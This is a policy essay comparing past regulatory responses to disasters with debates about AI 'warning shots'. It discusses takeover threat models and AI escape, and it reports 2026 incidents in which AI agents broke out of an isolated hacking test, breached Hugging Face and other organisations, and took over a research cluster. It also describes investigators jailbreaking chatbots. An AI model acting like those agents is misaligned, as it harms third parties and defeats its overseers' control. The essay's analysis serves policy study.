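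Twenty-two months after the Potomac collision, airlines were still not required to install ADS-B In. After Cerritos, Congress had passed the TCAS requirement in sixteen months. A law on ADS-B In still seemed fairly likely, so it was too early to call the Potomac case a failure. But a deadly accident in the capital, a long-standing recommendation and equipment already in airline use had not been enough to produce a prompt requirement.

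The military's role is the clearest difference between the two cases. Congress could require TCAS without asking the armed forces to change how they flew. Much of the dispute over the ROTOR Act has concerned aircraft that do not broadcast their position, although the NTSB concluded that the helicopter's lack of ADS-B Out did not contribute to this collision. The jet could not have received the signal, and controllers could already see the helicopter on radar. Military broadcasts will matter more if ADS-B In receivers become compulsory, because the receivers work best when every aircraft broadcasts its position.

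The quick closure of the helicopter route may also have made the remaining measures seem less urgent. That is hard to show, but it would help explain why the narrowest remedy came first and the general one has taken so long.

### Studies of many events

Researchers who study many events can include disasters that changed little, which partly protects against the selection problem. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States and found that the type of hazard strongly affected what followed. Earthquake scientists and engineers were organized, and after a large earthquake they could press Congress for research and safer building. Hurricanes caused enormous damage but had no comparable group, and Congress mostly debated relief for the victims.

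This comparison supports the idea that preparation matters. Engineers knew how to build houses that resist strong winds, but Birkland's finding suggests that, to be ready, a method also needs people who will argue for it when an event draws attention to the problem. Kefauver's staff did this for drug trials in 1962, and the NTSB has done it for ADS-B In.

*Policy Shock* (2017), a volume edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, covers oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in several countries. Its contributors found no standard response to a crisis. Some governments created new agencies or wrote new rules, while others made minor changes or none. The same event could also have different effects in different places. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors, while France continued to get most of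 its electricity from nuclear power. French and German officials had much the same technical evidence, so the difference must have come largely from politics and each country's existing plans.

New York City convened a panel of climate scientists in 2008, and the panel had published projections of sea-level rise before Hurricane Sandy flooded parts of the city in October 2012. Officials recalled the panel within about three months of the storm and used its updated projections in the rebuilding plan of June 2013. In *Hurricane Sandy and Adaptation Pathways in New York* (2014), Cynthia Rosenzweig and William Solecki, who had led the panel, argue that its earlier work helped the city respond. They were judging their own work, but their argument is plausible because a new group of scientists would have needed much longer to produce projections that the city could use.

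### Whether an event is necessary

A safety method can become compulsory without a disaster or scandal, as the third brake light did. On-road emissions testing is also evidence for this, because European governments approved the test procedure four months before the Volkswagen scandal.

An event seems to matter most when a requirement is expensive, an organized industry opposes it, and the regulator needs new powers from a legislature. Kefauver's bill was close to failing before the thalidomide story broke. The FAA had left TCAS to voluntary development until the Cerritos collision. The brake light faced none of these obstacles to the same degree.

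The drug law of 1938 is an exception even to this version. Many manufacturers opposed the bill and Congress had to pass it, yet Cavers thought some law would have passed without the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths.

### Whether the method has to be ready

Congress required controlled trials for drugs in 1962, almost eight years before the FDA finished defining them. That law is the best counterexample to the claim that a method must be fully developed before a law can require it.

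This worked because researchers had already shown that a controlled trial could give a clear answer. Tests for birth defects were much less advanced in 1962, and the FDA issued guidelines on them only after researchers had learned from thalidomide which animals to use. No requirement followed the San Diego collision of 1978, when nobody had a collision warning system suitable for busy airspace.

In none of these cases did a government successfully require a method that nobody had yet made work. Regulators came closest with air bags, which NHTSA tried to require before carmakers had finished developing them. That requirement was long delayed, but mostly for political and legal reasons, so the case is weak evidence that the technology was the obstacle. The families' complaint about the ALERT Act involves the same problem today, since a law can set a deadline for equipment that manufacturers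 do not yet sell.

The evidence therefore supports a modest requirement for readiness, that someone has shown the method works. The method need not already be in a written standard or a draft rule. The selection problem limits this conclusion, because the evidence comes mostly from cases in which a rule followed.

### Whether readiness affects content more than timing

The timing of government action often seems to depend on events, while the requirements come from earlier work. NHTSA based much of its first set of car standards on government purchasing rules and industry practice. The FDA modeled its laboratory rules on those for drug factories. New York used projections from a panel it had set up four years before Sandy. In the Potomac case, the main equipment proposal had been NTSB policy since 2008, and its timing has depended on the collision, the Pentagon and negotiations between the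 House and Senate.

Volkswagen is the hardest case for this claim. The committee could vote on limits within forty days because so much of the work was already done. But this readiness affected the timing much more than it affected the most disputed question, how much pollution a car could emit on the road, which governments settled by bargaining.

The history of collision warning supports the same conclusion. The technology was closer to ready in 1986 than in 1978, which is one of the most likely reasons why the 1986 Cerritos collision led to a device requirement and the 1978 San Diego collision did not. So a requirement has to wait if no workable method exists, but officials can act within weeks or months if they already have a proposal. Between these extremes, a method's readiness seems to affect what the rule contains more than when it arrives.

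## Arguments about AI warning shots and preparing for them

People who worry about advanced AI call their version of a focusing event a "warning shot". Some expect one to bring regulation, much as thalidomide and the Cerritos collision did. Others think that it would change little, that people would draw the wrong lesson from it, or that no such event will come before the catastrophe itself.

### Competing definitions

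Under the strictest definition, a warning shot is an AI system's failed attempt to seize control from people. A looser definition requires only that a system already in use causes obvious harm. Deception in a laboratory test would not count, but a system misleading its customers and trying to avoid detection would. The loosest definition covers any event that makes extreme future risks vivid, including a sudden jump in ability, so some people count the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, although it injured nobody.

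Arguments about the likelihood of warning shots are often arguments about these definitions. Someone can be confident that an AI will one day embezzle money from a company and still think a failed takeover is unlikely.

The public also has to infer more from an AI warning shot than from Birkland's focusing events. After the Cerritos midair collision, the danger was another collision like it. A warning shot is supposed to reveal a danger much larger than the harm it caused, and perhaps of a different kind.

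The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen thinks the idea of a warning shot is circular. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, he calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If the event did serious harm, people would call it a disaster instead, so a warning shot has to be mild enough that anyone who doubts the danger can describe it as a minor bug. People who say they will worry once they see a warning shot are in effect saying that they will worry once something convinces them to.

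Branwen's main example is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft search chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. It couldn't carry out the threats, so many people found them funny. Microsoft patched the chatbot, and Sydney became an internet joke. He expects other early attempts at manipulation to look just as clumsy. Adults laugh when a small child threatens them because nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but nobody has a similar reason to be confident about AI.

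He also points out that people can interpret a near miss in two ways. People who study the Cold War's nuclear false alarms may conclude that the world was lucky, or that the danger was never serious because no war followed. Industrial accidents often follow a series of small faults that staff had learned to ignore, a habit that sociologists call the normalization of deviance.

The objection is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises to act after a warning shot without saying what would count as one, but it does not show that events cannot persuade people. Birkland's definition avoids a similar problem by relying on features that observers can check when an event happens. People could do the same for AI by agreeing beforehand that, for example, a system copying itself to computers outside its developer's control would count as a warning shot.

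### The hopeful argument

Supporters of the hopeful view point out that the worst AI risks are abstract. Many officials think they sound too much like science fiction to justify a law, and governments are generally poor at acting on forecasts. After a visible failure, officials would be asked to respond to a real event instead of a hypothetical one. The failure could persuade people who distrust predictions, and each of them would know that everyone else had seen the same news.

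Before the incidents of summer 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that much stronger government action might eventually be justified, but that this would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

The reaction to ChatGPT offers some support. Within about a year of its release, thousands of researchers had signed open letters, European legislators had amended their draft AI law, and several governments were setting up institutes to study AI safety. But an international summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 produced only a non-binding declaration.

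*We might get lucky with AGI warning shots. Let's be ready* calls for people to prepare governments to respond "quickly and decisively" to later warnings about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Its writer had been slightly against talking to governments about AGI, for fear that they would invest in the technology and speed it up, but changed strategy after ChatGPT started a race anyway.

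After AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, Joe Borelli, a former Republican leader on the New York City Council, asked the government to make companies report such incidents. In the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), he called the break-ins AI's version of laboratory leaks, and acknowledged that no Republican likes to lead on regulation. He did not want to stop the expansion of AI, and he thought that pacing American development would be futile unless China did the same. One opinion article is slight evidence of a wider change, but it is the kind of response that writers who are hopeful about warning shots predict.

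Another hopeful argument is that small accidents would make AI safer even if they had no political effect. Engineers can study a real failure in detail, reproduce it and look for a remedy, as accident investigators do after a plane crash.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI developers can learn from accidents as NASA did after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967. They draw the contrast in *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line and redesign the cabin. When an AI behaves badly, its developer usually retrains it until the behavior becomes rare, without learning exactly why it happened. The contrast is fair for what happens inside a model, but less so for the software and permissions around it,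 which engineers can inspect and repair in the ordinary way.

### Soares and the lesson of the pandemic

The best-known case against relying on warning shots comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI. In early 2021 he advised people to do all they could to improve government policy on biological risks, because he saw the pandemic as a practice run for AI. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) judged that their effort had been valiant but had achieved "approximately nothing".

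Soares's test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them deadlier or more contagious. Restricting it should have been fairly easy, because governments often paid for the laboratories, only a small number of researchers wanted to do the work, and a pandemic had just killed millions of people. AI companies, by contrast, have enormous commercial reasons to continue, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Soares concluded that a world unable to coordinate on restricting dangerous virus research would not coordinate on restricting AI.

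He considered two replies. The first was that AI might need only modest help from governments, a view he admitted he did not really understand. The second was that the people giving sensible advice might have been too junior, in which case they would have more influence in twenty years. He had some sympathy for the second reply but doubted that even senior advisers change much.

Readers of the post offered several counterexamples:

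- The US government acted forcefully after the attacks of September 11, 2001.
- Governments and companies repaired the "Y2K" date fault in computers before it could do much damage.
- The Nunn-Lugar program helped former Soviet republics secure and dismantle nuclear weapons.
- Public agencies track asteroids that might hit the Earth.

One reader answered that Soares did not believe governments always fail, but thought that controlling advanced AI was harder than any of these tasks, so a government would have to perform better than any government ever had. If so, the disagreement is mainly about how difficult the AI problem is, and the pandemic provides little evidence about that. Another reader noted that campaigns for major legislation commonly take six to ten years, so Soares had judged this campaign early.

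Later events partly support that reader's view. Borelli reports that the White House signed an order in July 2026 to ban funding of gain-of-function research, after a similar order in 2025. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson writes in *Caring, the problem within* that the United States acted only after 13 years of effort, and that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia had not done the same.

So "approximately nothing" is out of date for the United States, although Soares was right that no global ban would come soon. The first order came about five years after the pandemic began, and after a change of president. A funding restriction also doesn't cover privately funded work. The danger from AI might grow so quickly that a useful response after five years could be nearly as bad as no response.

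### Misread events and harmful responses

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development share Soares's doubts for a different reason. They think people recognize a warning only if they already understand what it would mean. If an AI that runs life-support machines let thousands of patients die to reduce costs and suffering, for example, hospitals would report the deaths one at a time and might blame a power failure or a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. The public might then argue about end-of-life care instead of AI.

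A forecasting study published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024 suggests that firm skeptics of AI risk would be hard to persuade. They initially put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.1%. They expected to raise that estimate to about 1% if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but to only about 0.25% after a series of AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. These answers are difficult to interpret because a skeptic might take the danger more seriously after a disaster but also expect governments to respond well enough to reduce it.

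More damaging attacks do not always get more attention. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did no physical damage and never reached the pipeline's controls. But the company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for gasoline, and the White House became involved.

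AI may also be hard to identify as the cause. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help design a virus, the virus might contain no sign of the chatbot's involvement. Investigators would need records from the company that runs the chatbot, which might not have kept them or might be reluctant to hand them over.

People can correctly identify the cause of a disaster and still respond badly. The companion page to *If Anyone Builds It* describes a hypothetical AI-assisted biological attack after which AI companies demand to build better AI for defense as fast as possible. If the attacker had tricked the system into helping, the companies could argue that it had been too stupid to notice and should be made smarter. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 similarly alarmed Americans and led to a race. Less than a year later, Congress passed a large education act to help the United States catch up, and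 by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had more than tripled.

The campaigners are right that interpretation matters, but they may overestimate how many people need to be prepared. Most Americans in 1962 knew nothing about the design of drug trials. They wanted Congress to act, and Kefauver's staff and the FDA already had specific changes in mind. A small group of prepared officials can be enough to get a law passed. Such a group also has great influence over what the law contains, which is partly why Congress responded to birth defects by requiring proof that drugs work.

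### The chance that no survivable warning comes

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more basic objection. They argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would give no warning, because it would have no reason to act against people until it was confident of winning. Any warning would have to come from a weaker system, which in their view would fail in odd and mostly harmless ways that people can explain away, rather than cause a smaller version of the same disaster. By the time an attempt succeeds, the earlier failures will have made the subject seem old.

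It could also become too late to act without anyone noticing. If hospitals, banks and armies already depended on a system when it first misbehaved, shutting it down might look more dangerous than patching it.

People who expect warnings reply that the way companies develop AI makes early mistakes more likely. Companies replace their models often, so a system with bad aims might act too soon because it expects to be replaced before it gets another chance. A system can also be very good at writing software but bad at judging whether it is being watched. Both points make it more plausible that a dangerous system would be caught before it could do irreversible harm.

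The incidents of 2026 have settled part of this dispute by showing that AI agents can do real, unauthorized damage and be caught, so warnings in the looser sense do occur. They provide little evidence of how a much more capable system would behave, because the agents involved were not strong enough to test the claim.

### Warning shots and international agreements

A national law may not be enough for a risk that could begin in any country with the right computers. Governments have sometimes made treaties before a disaster, as they did for Antarctica in 1959 and outer space in 1967, but people who hope for an AI agreement more often cite crises. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 are useful to compare because they are well documented and led to very different amounts of cooperation. They are not a fair sample of crises, though, because they are the ones people in AI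 policy already like to discuss.

| Event | Harm crossed borders | Cause clear during negotiations | Existing body | Main international result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | No | Yes | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Voluntary safety reviews, no treaty |
| Ozone hole, reported May 1985 | Yes | Not fully | UN Environment Programme | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 |
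| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Yes | Yes | IAEA | Two treaties, September 1986 |
| COVID-19, from early 2020 | Yes | No | World Health Organization | Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 |

Three Mile Island exposed faults that the United States could correct by itself. Other countries sent observers and reviewed their own plants, but they had no common problem that required a treaty. Chernobyl spread radioactive material across Europe, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted one treaty on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and another on helping countries respond to them.

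The IAEA made that speed possible. The Soviet Union and its Western rivals were already members, so they didn't have to agree on a host for the talks. The agency employed nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty. It had published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. The main ideas had reached the third step of the four-step scale before the explosion.

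The ozone agreement had similar foundations. Scientists warned in 1974 that chemicals called CFCs could destroy ozone. Governments signed a general treaty on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, dropped its opposition to international limits. Chemists knew of likely substitutes, but companies were not yet selling them on the necessary scale.

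COVID-19 did much more harm than the other three events, but the international agreement that followed took the longest to reach. Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate it and took over three years to finish. The agreement cannot be directly enforced, the United States stayed out, and negotiators postponed the details of how countries would share samples of dangerous viruses. China and the United States also argued bitterly over the origin of the disease.

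The comparison suggests that an agreement is more likely under five conditions: a trusted institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests are compatible, and a workable solution is available. The list is sensible, but the evidence for each condition is thin, because five conditions can combine in 32 ways and the comparison has only four cases. The ozone case counts against treating a clear cause as essential, because governments negotiated the protocol on the basis of a strong theory, which scientists did not confirm until around the time of the signing.

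A severe disaster does not guarantee a treaty. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum rating as Chernobyl on the international scale for nuclear accidents, and the IAEA already existed, but the main result was a non-binding action plan.

AI meets few of these conditions. No international body combines technical knowledge of the most advanced systems with the standing that the IAEA had in 1986. An AI failure can involve the model, the company that deployed it, the customer and an attacker, so those involved can blame one another or the model. The largest powers also see AI as a source of military and economic advantage, which was not true of CFCs.

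### What people could prepare

The doubters and the hopeful writers largely agree on what to do next. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the most advanced AI development without waiting for a disaster, but they also think a warning would be far more useful to people who had prepared for it. The earlier cases point to several kinds of preparation.

One way to prepare is to have a draft law that legislators have already debated. The cases with a pending proposal produced a rule within a year, and a proposal that opponents have had time to attack is less likely to contain an obvious mistake. The cases give little support for secrecy, though some AI policy writers recommend keeping proposals in reserve until attention is high. Kefauver's bill and the European road test had both been public for some time before the events that helped them.

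A law also needs a reliable measurement. The American court that rejected the crash-test dummy in 1972 would probably have been as strict about a test whose results varied between laboratories. AI researchers could have two teams test the same model independently and publish how far their results differ. They could also check whether a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests.

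Once a measurement works, an expert body can turn it into a standard, and a government can try out that standard in its own purchasing, as the United States did with car safety equipment.

Training inspectors takes longer than writing documents. The FDA started inspecting toxicology laboratories before its rules for them took effect. AI regulators will need people who can read a company's logs and reconstruct what a system did. Companies hold most of the evidence and have the most to lose from publishing it. Mandatory incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers would have to be in place before a warning shot, because afterward a company may have deleted or lost its records.

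Finally, a government or company can commit itself to a particular action if a stated event occurs, such as suspending a model if testers find that it can copy itself to outside computers. This answers much of Branwen's complaint about circularity, because the parties decide what counts before they know who will be embarrassed. The trigger should be a clear yes or no where possible. In experiments, Rachit Dubey and colleagues found that people judged climate change to be more serious when shown whether a lake had frozen each winter than when shown a gradual rise in temperature. AI progress also arrives in many small steps, so a yes-or-no trigger could keep people from slowly getting used to the danger. A trigger in a statute is more dependable than a voluntary promise, which a company can rewrite shortly before it applies.

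### Objections to preparing early

An early standard can lock in a poor method. David Collingridge described the underlying dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society can easily change a new technology but cannot foresee its harms, and by the time the harms are clear, the technology has become expensive to change. AI evaluation is a young field, so an early official test could be weak, and a company could pass it and then cite the result as proof that its system was safe.

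The European laboratory test for diesels and the weight that regulators gave GLP studies of BPA show that this can happen, but they are stronger arguments for careful drafting than for delay. An AI law could state the duty and leave the tests to a regulator, as the 1962 drug amendments did, and require the regulator to review the tests every year. The drawback, as drug companies found, is that for a time nobody knows exactly what will satisfy the regulator.

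Duties to report serious incidents, keep logs and admit inspectors are much less likely than some other methods to go out of date, because they do not depend on which evaluation turns out to be best. Governments that want to begin with the safest choices could begin with these.

Some people say openly that they hope for a warning shot. Many of their colleagues object that this is callous, because it means hoping for a disaster that kills or injures other people. The hope may also encourage them to neglect the slower work of persuasion. People can prepare for a disaster without wanting one, as firefighters do when they train. But the ethical objection does apply to anyone who would leave a known fault in place because an accident might be politically useful.

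A related complaint is that advocates would exploit victims to pass laws they already wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares give an uncomfortable example of this when they mention that American officials who already wanted to remove Iraq's government used the September 11 attacks as an excuse. They cite this to show that a prepared group can redirect the response to a shock, and suggest that politicians might use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence. The Iraq case is a poor model for AI policy because the invasion did not address the source of the attacks.

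The test of fit, which asks whether a proposal would have prevented the event cited in its favor, is a partial defense against opportunism. Advocates whose proposal fails this test should argue for it on other evidence. Publishing proposals and triggers early also helps, because the public can then see whether a group is applying a standard it had already defended or one it has just invented. Groups that treat every odd result as a warning shot will have less credibility when a serious one occurs.

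### Where the historical comparison breaks down

The politics of the earlier cases seem likely to recur with AI. Attention fades, organized industries resist expensive requirements, and officials under pressure adopt whatever proposal is available. The technical comparison is weaker.

AI changes much faster than cars, drugs and airliners, whose basic design changed so slowly that regulators in the five cases could adopt methods that were many years old. AI companies now release new models every few months, and a test that separates safe systems from dangerous ones this year may be useless the next. A sixteen-month wait like the one after Cerritos could span several generations of models.

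Regulators also learned from repeated harms, such as car crashes. AI-assisted fraud and hacking are frequent enough to study in this way. Nobody can study a permanent loss of human control this way because the first case might be the last, so a rule against it would have to be based on indirect evidence.

The parties to the earlier disputes usually also agreed on a unit of measurement. European governments disagreed about how much NOx a diesel car could emit, but they all accepted milligrams per kilometer as the unit. Researchers have no comparable unit for an AI's tendency to deceive, and they often disagree about whether a particular result shows deception.

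International competition may be the largest difference. The United States could require collision warning on foreign airliners that entered its airspace, and the EU could test every car sold in its market. A country cannot protect itself in the same way from an AI system that a foreign company uses only inside its own offices. Governments that fear falling behind will also be reluctant to restrain their own companies first. Cold War rivals signed both treaties within months of Chernobyl, which is a limited reason for hope. But they agreed only to report accidents and help one another, and nobody had to give up a reactor. A similar agreement to report serious AI incidents is probably much easier to reach than a limit on what countries may build.

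## The AI incidents of 2026 and the methods that were ready

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The breach did limited damage, but OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and members of Congress introduced a bill two days after the company admitted its part. A pause in some of OpenAI's training, a voluntary industry pledge and a lawsuit followed. By early December, the breach had not clearly led to any new legal duty for AI developers.

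### The breach and other disclosures

The agents were taking a test of their ability to find and exploit software flaws, and they were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never planned to release. The model ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Agents that were stuck on the test looked for answers elsewhere.

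The agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face said the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be related to such tests. It disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. By then the agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

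In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not understand how serious that behavior was. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis on August 26. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, so their analysis did not cover the weeks of missed warnings.

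Other companies found similar problems. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had broken into three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta also said its systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges further incidents involving Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.

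### Responses up to December 2026

The table separates what companies chose to do from what a government could make them do. It includes two legal dates that readers could easily mistake for responses to the breach.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| July 6 | Illinois enacts yearly outside audits, starting in 2028 | Binding law, before the breach |
| July 23 | Members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal |
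| August 2 | The European Commission gains power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models | Binding law, on a date set in 2024 |
| August | OpenAI announces a pause in training models intended for release | Company pause |
| September | Senators from both parties demand information from OpenAI | Investigation |
| September | California enacts SB 813 and AB 1405, on AI auditors | Binding law |
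| September 29 | Major AI companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary pledge |
| November 10 | House members introduce the American AI Security Act | Proposal |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | Lawsuit |
| November 18 | California's governor releases recommendations for stricter AI laws | Proposal |

OpenAI's pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had tested its new safeguards. OpenAI described these steps as costly, but it could end them without anyone else's approval.

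The White House accord is also voluntary. In *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the new rules, Tam lists it with other industry-led safeguards and notes that the mandatory proposals in Congress have not yet become law. President Trump had taken a similar approach before the breach. His June 2 executive order set up a framework for government testing of new models but expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

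The lawsuit could have more force. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that OpenAI's poorly secured tests created a public nuisance and violated the state's unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and a court order to stop the conduct. The order, if granted, would place an enforceable duty on OpenAI without a new law. The FDA likewise relied on existing powers to create its laboratory rules. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI company had found.

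### What the incidents could have changed

The Illinois law, SB 315, has the clearest timeline. According to AnIntent, which cites NBC News, the state Senate passed it 52 to 5 in May and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, ten days before anyone outside the companies knew of the breach. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

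Illinois legislators reached near agreement on the law without a disaster, much as American regulators did over the third brake light. The law also required fairly little of companies at first. During the debate, lawmakers clarified who could be an auditor, protected company secrets and moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028, according to Rewind 93.5. In the final law, only the audits are delayed until 2028, and the other duties begin in January 2027. Anthropic supported the bill. One of its sponsors, Daniel Didech, compared it to government safeguards for cars and air travel, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

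The European date was set even earlier. The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024 but made the Commission wait two years to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The breach could influence how strictly officials use those powers, but it did not create them. It is also unclear how far the Act covers a research model that a company uses only internally, since most of the Act's duties apply to models that companies place on the European market.

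The breach's effect on California's laws is harder to judge. Legislators introduced SB 813 and AB 1405 in early 2025, well over a year before the breach. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that check AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed both bills in September. A California governor has about a month at most to act on a bill, so both must have reached him after OpenAI's disclosure. The news may have won some votes or made a veto less likely, but the bills' main ideas predated it.

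The incidents had a clearer effect on how quickly the state acted. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the governor's September executive order as a response to alarm over the incidents. The order told state agencies to implement the two new laws faster and convened experts to recommend stronger ones. In November those experts advised the state to require independent testing of AI models, which implies that the September laws regulated auditors but did not require developers to use them.

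None of the binding laws in the table therefore took its main content from the breach. Legislators rarely write and pass a law within a few months. Even the quick European vote on diesel limits had been planned before the Volkswagen scandal.

### Which rules would have covered the breach

California's law on reporting AI incidents, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, but state officials said the breach fell below its reporting threshold. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law's author, Senator Scott Wiener, blamed the choice of a narrower bill. Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Eight members of Congress had written to Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", as Mission Local noted after the breach.

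ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* says that SB 53 requires reports only in cases of physical harm, but the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it, and most of the other categories require a death or an injury. SB 1047 would have counted incidents in which a model acted on its own, without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of severe harm. That definition might well have covered the breach.

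*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may be ineffective and late ones may leave people unprotected. SB 53 was meant to produce better evidence for later laws by requiring companies to disclose risks and incidents, but it did not require a report on one of the most informative AI incidents of the year.

Some of the new proposals would not have covered the breach either. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their largest systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and a company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes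 that a reportable incident must happen outside "structured testing" and that the bill covers systems offered to other parties. The agents began their attack during a structured test, and OpenAI had not released the main model.

The American AI Security Act would probably have missed it too. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the act would require the National Security Agency to examine powerful models before release. A company could therefore train a model and use it internally for months before the review began.

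After the breach, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The proposal directly addresses the July failure, though it would also require competitors to adopt a practice that OpenAI had just adopted itself.

California's November recommendations go further. They would require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and would cut the time for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours. The state could order an immediate shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or loss of control, and the developer could challenge the order in court. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts.

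### How ready five safety methods were

The breach also affected methods at very different stages. The table shows where each stood on the four-step scale in early July 2026, when Illinois signed its law.

| Method | What it assesses | Main users | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Whether a model can help with serious harm, such as hacking | Developers, government institutes and nonprofit testers | Tried in the field, with a general duty already in EU law |
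| Outside audits | Whether a company follows its safety rules | Nonprofit and commercial auditors | Tried in the field, with a law just signed in Illinois |
| Incident reporting | How often systems fail, and how badly | Developers and state agencies | Already law in California |
| Safety cases | Whether the evidence supports a claim that a system is safe enough | A few developers and government researchers | Shown in research, with early trials |
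| Monitoring of written reasoning | Whether a model's working notes reveal misconduct | Developers, on their own models | Tried in the field |

**Dangerous-capability tests** are the most widely used of the five methods, but testers have not agreed on a standard set. The EU's AI Act nonetheless requires developers of the riskiest models to follow "standardised protocols".

A federal audit published in November shows how hard it is to get reliable failure rates from such tests. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tried to get Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to help plan attacks. They got past the safeguards of all four in less than 12 hours each and judged the resulting plans largely viable. However, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, the GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to reach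 statistical significance or compare the products.

**Outside audits** check a company's conduct, so they are more like GLP than like a drug trial. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from asking companies to document their safety practices to requiring them to show that those practices work as intended. An auditor can find that a company followed its own plan without showing that the plan is good. An audit of OpenAI would have exposed the gap in monitoring only if the company's plan had promised to monitor internal tests.

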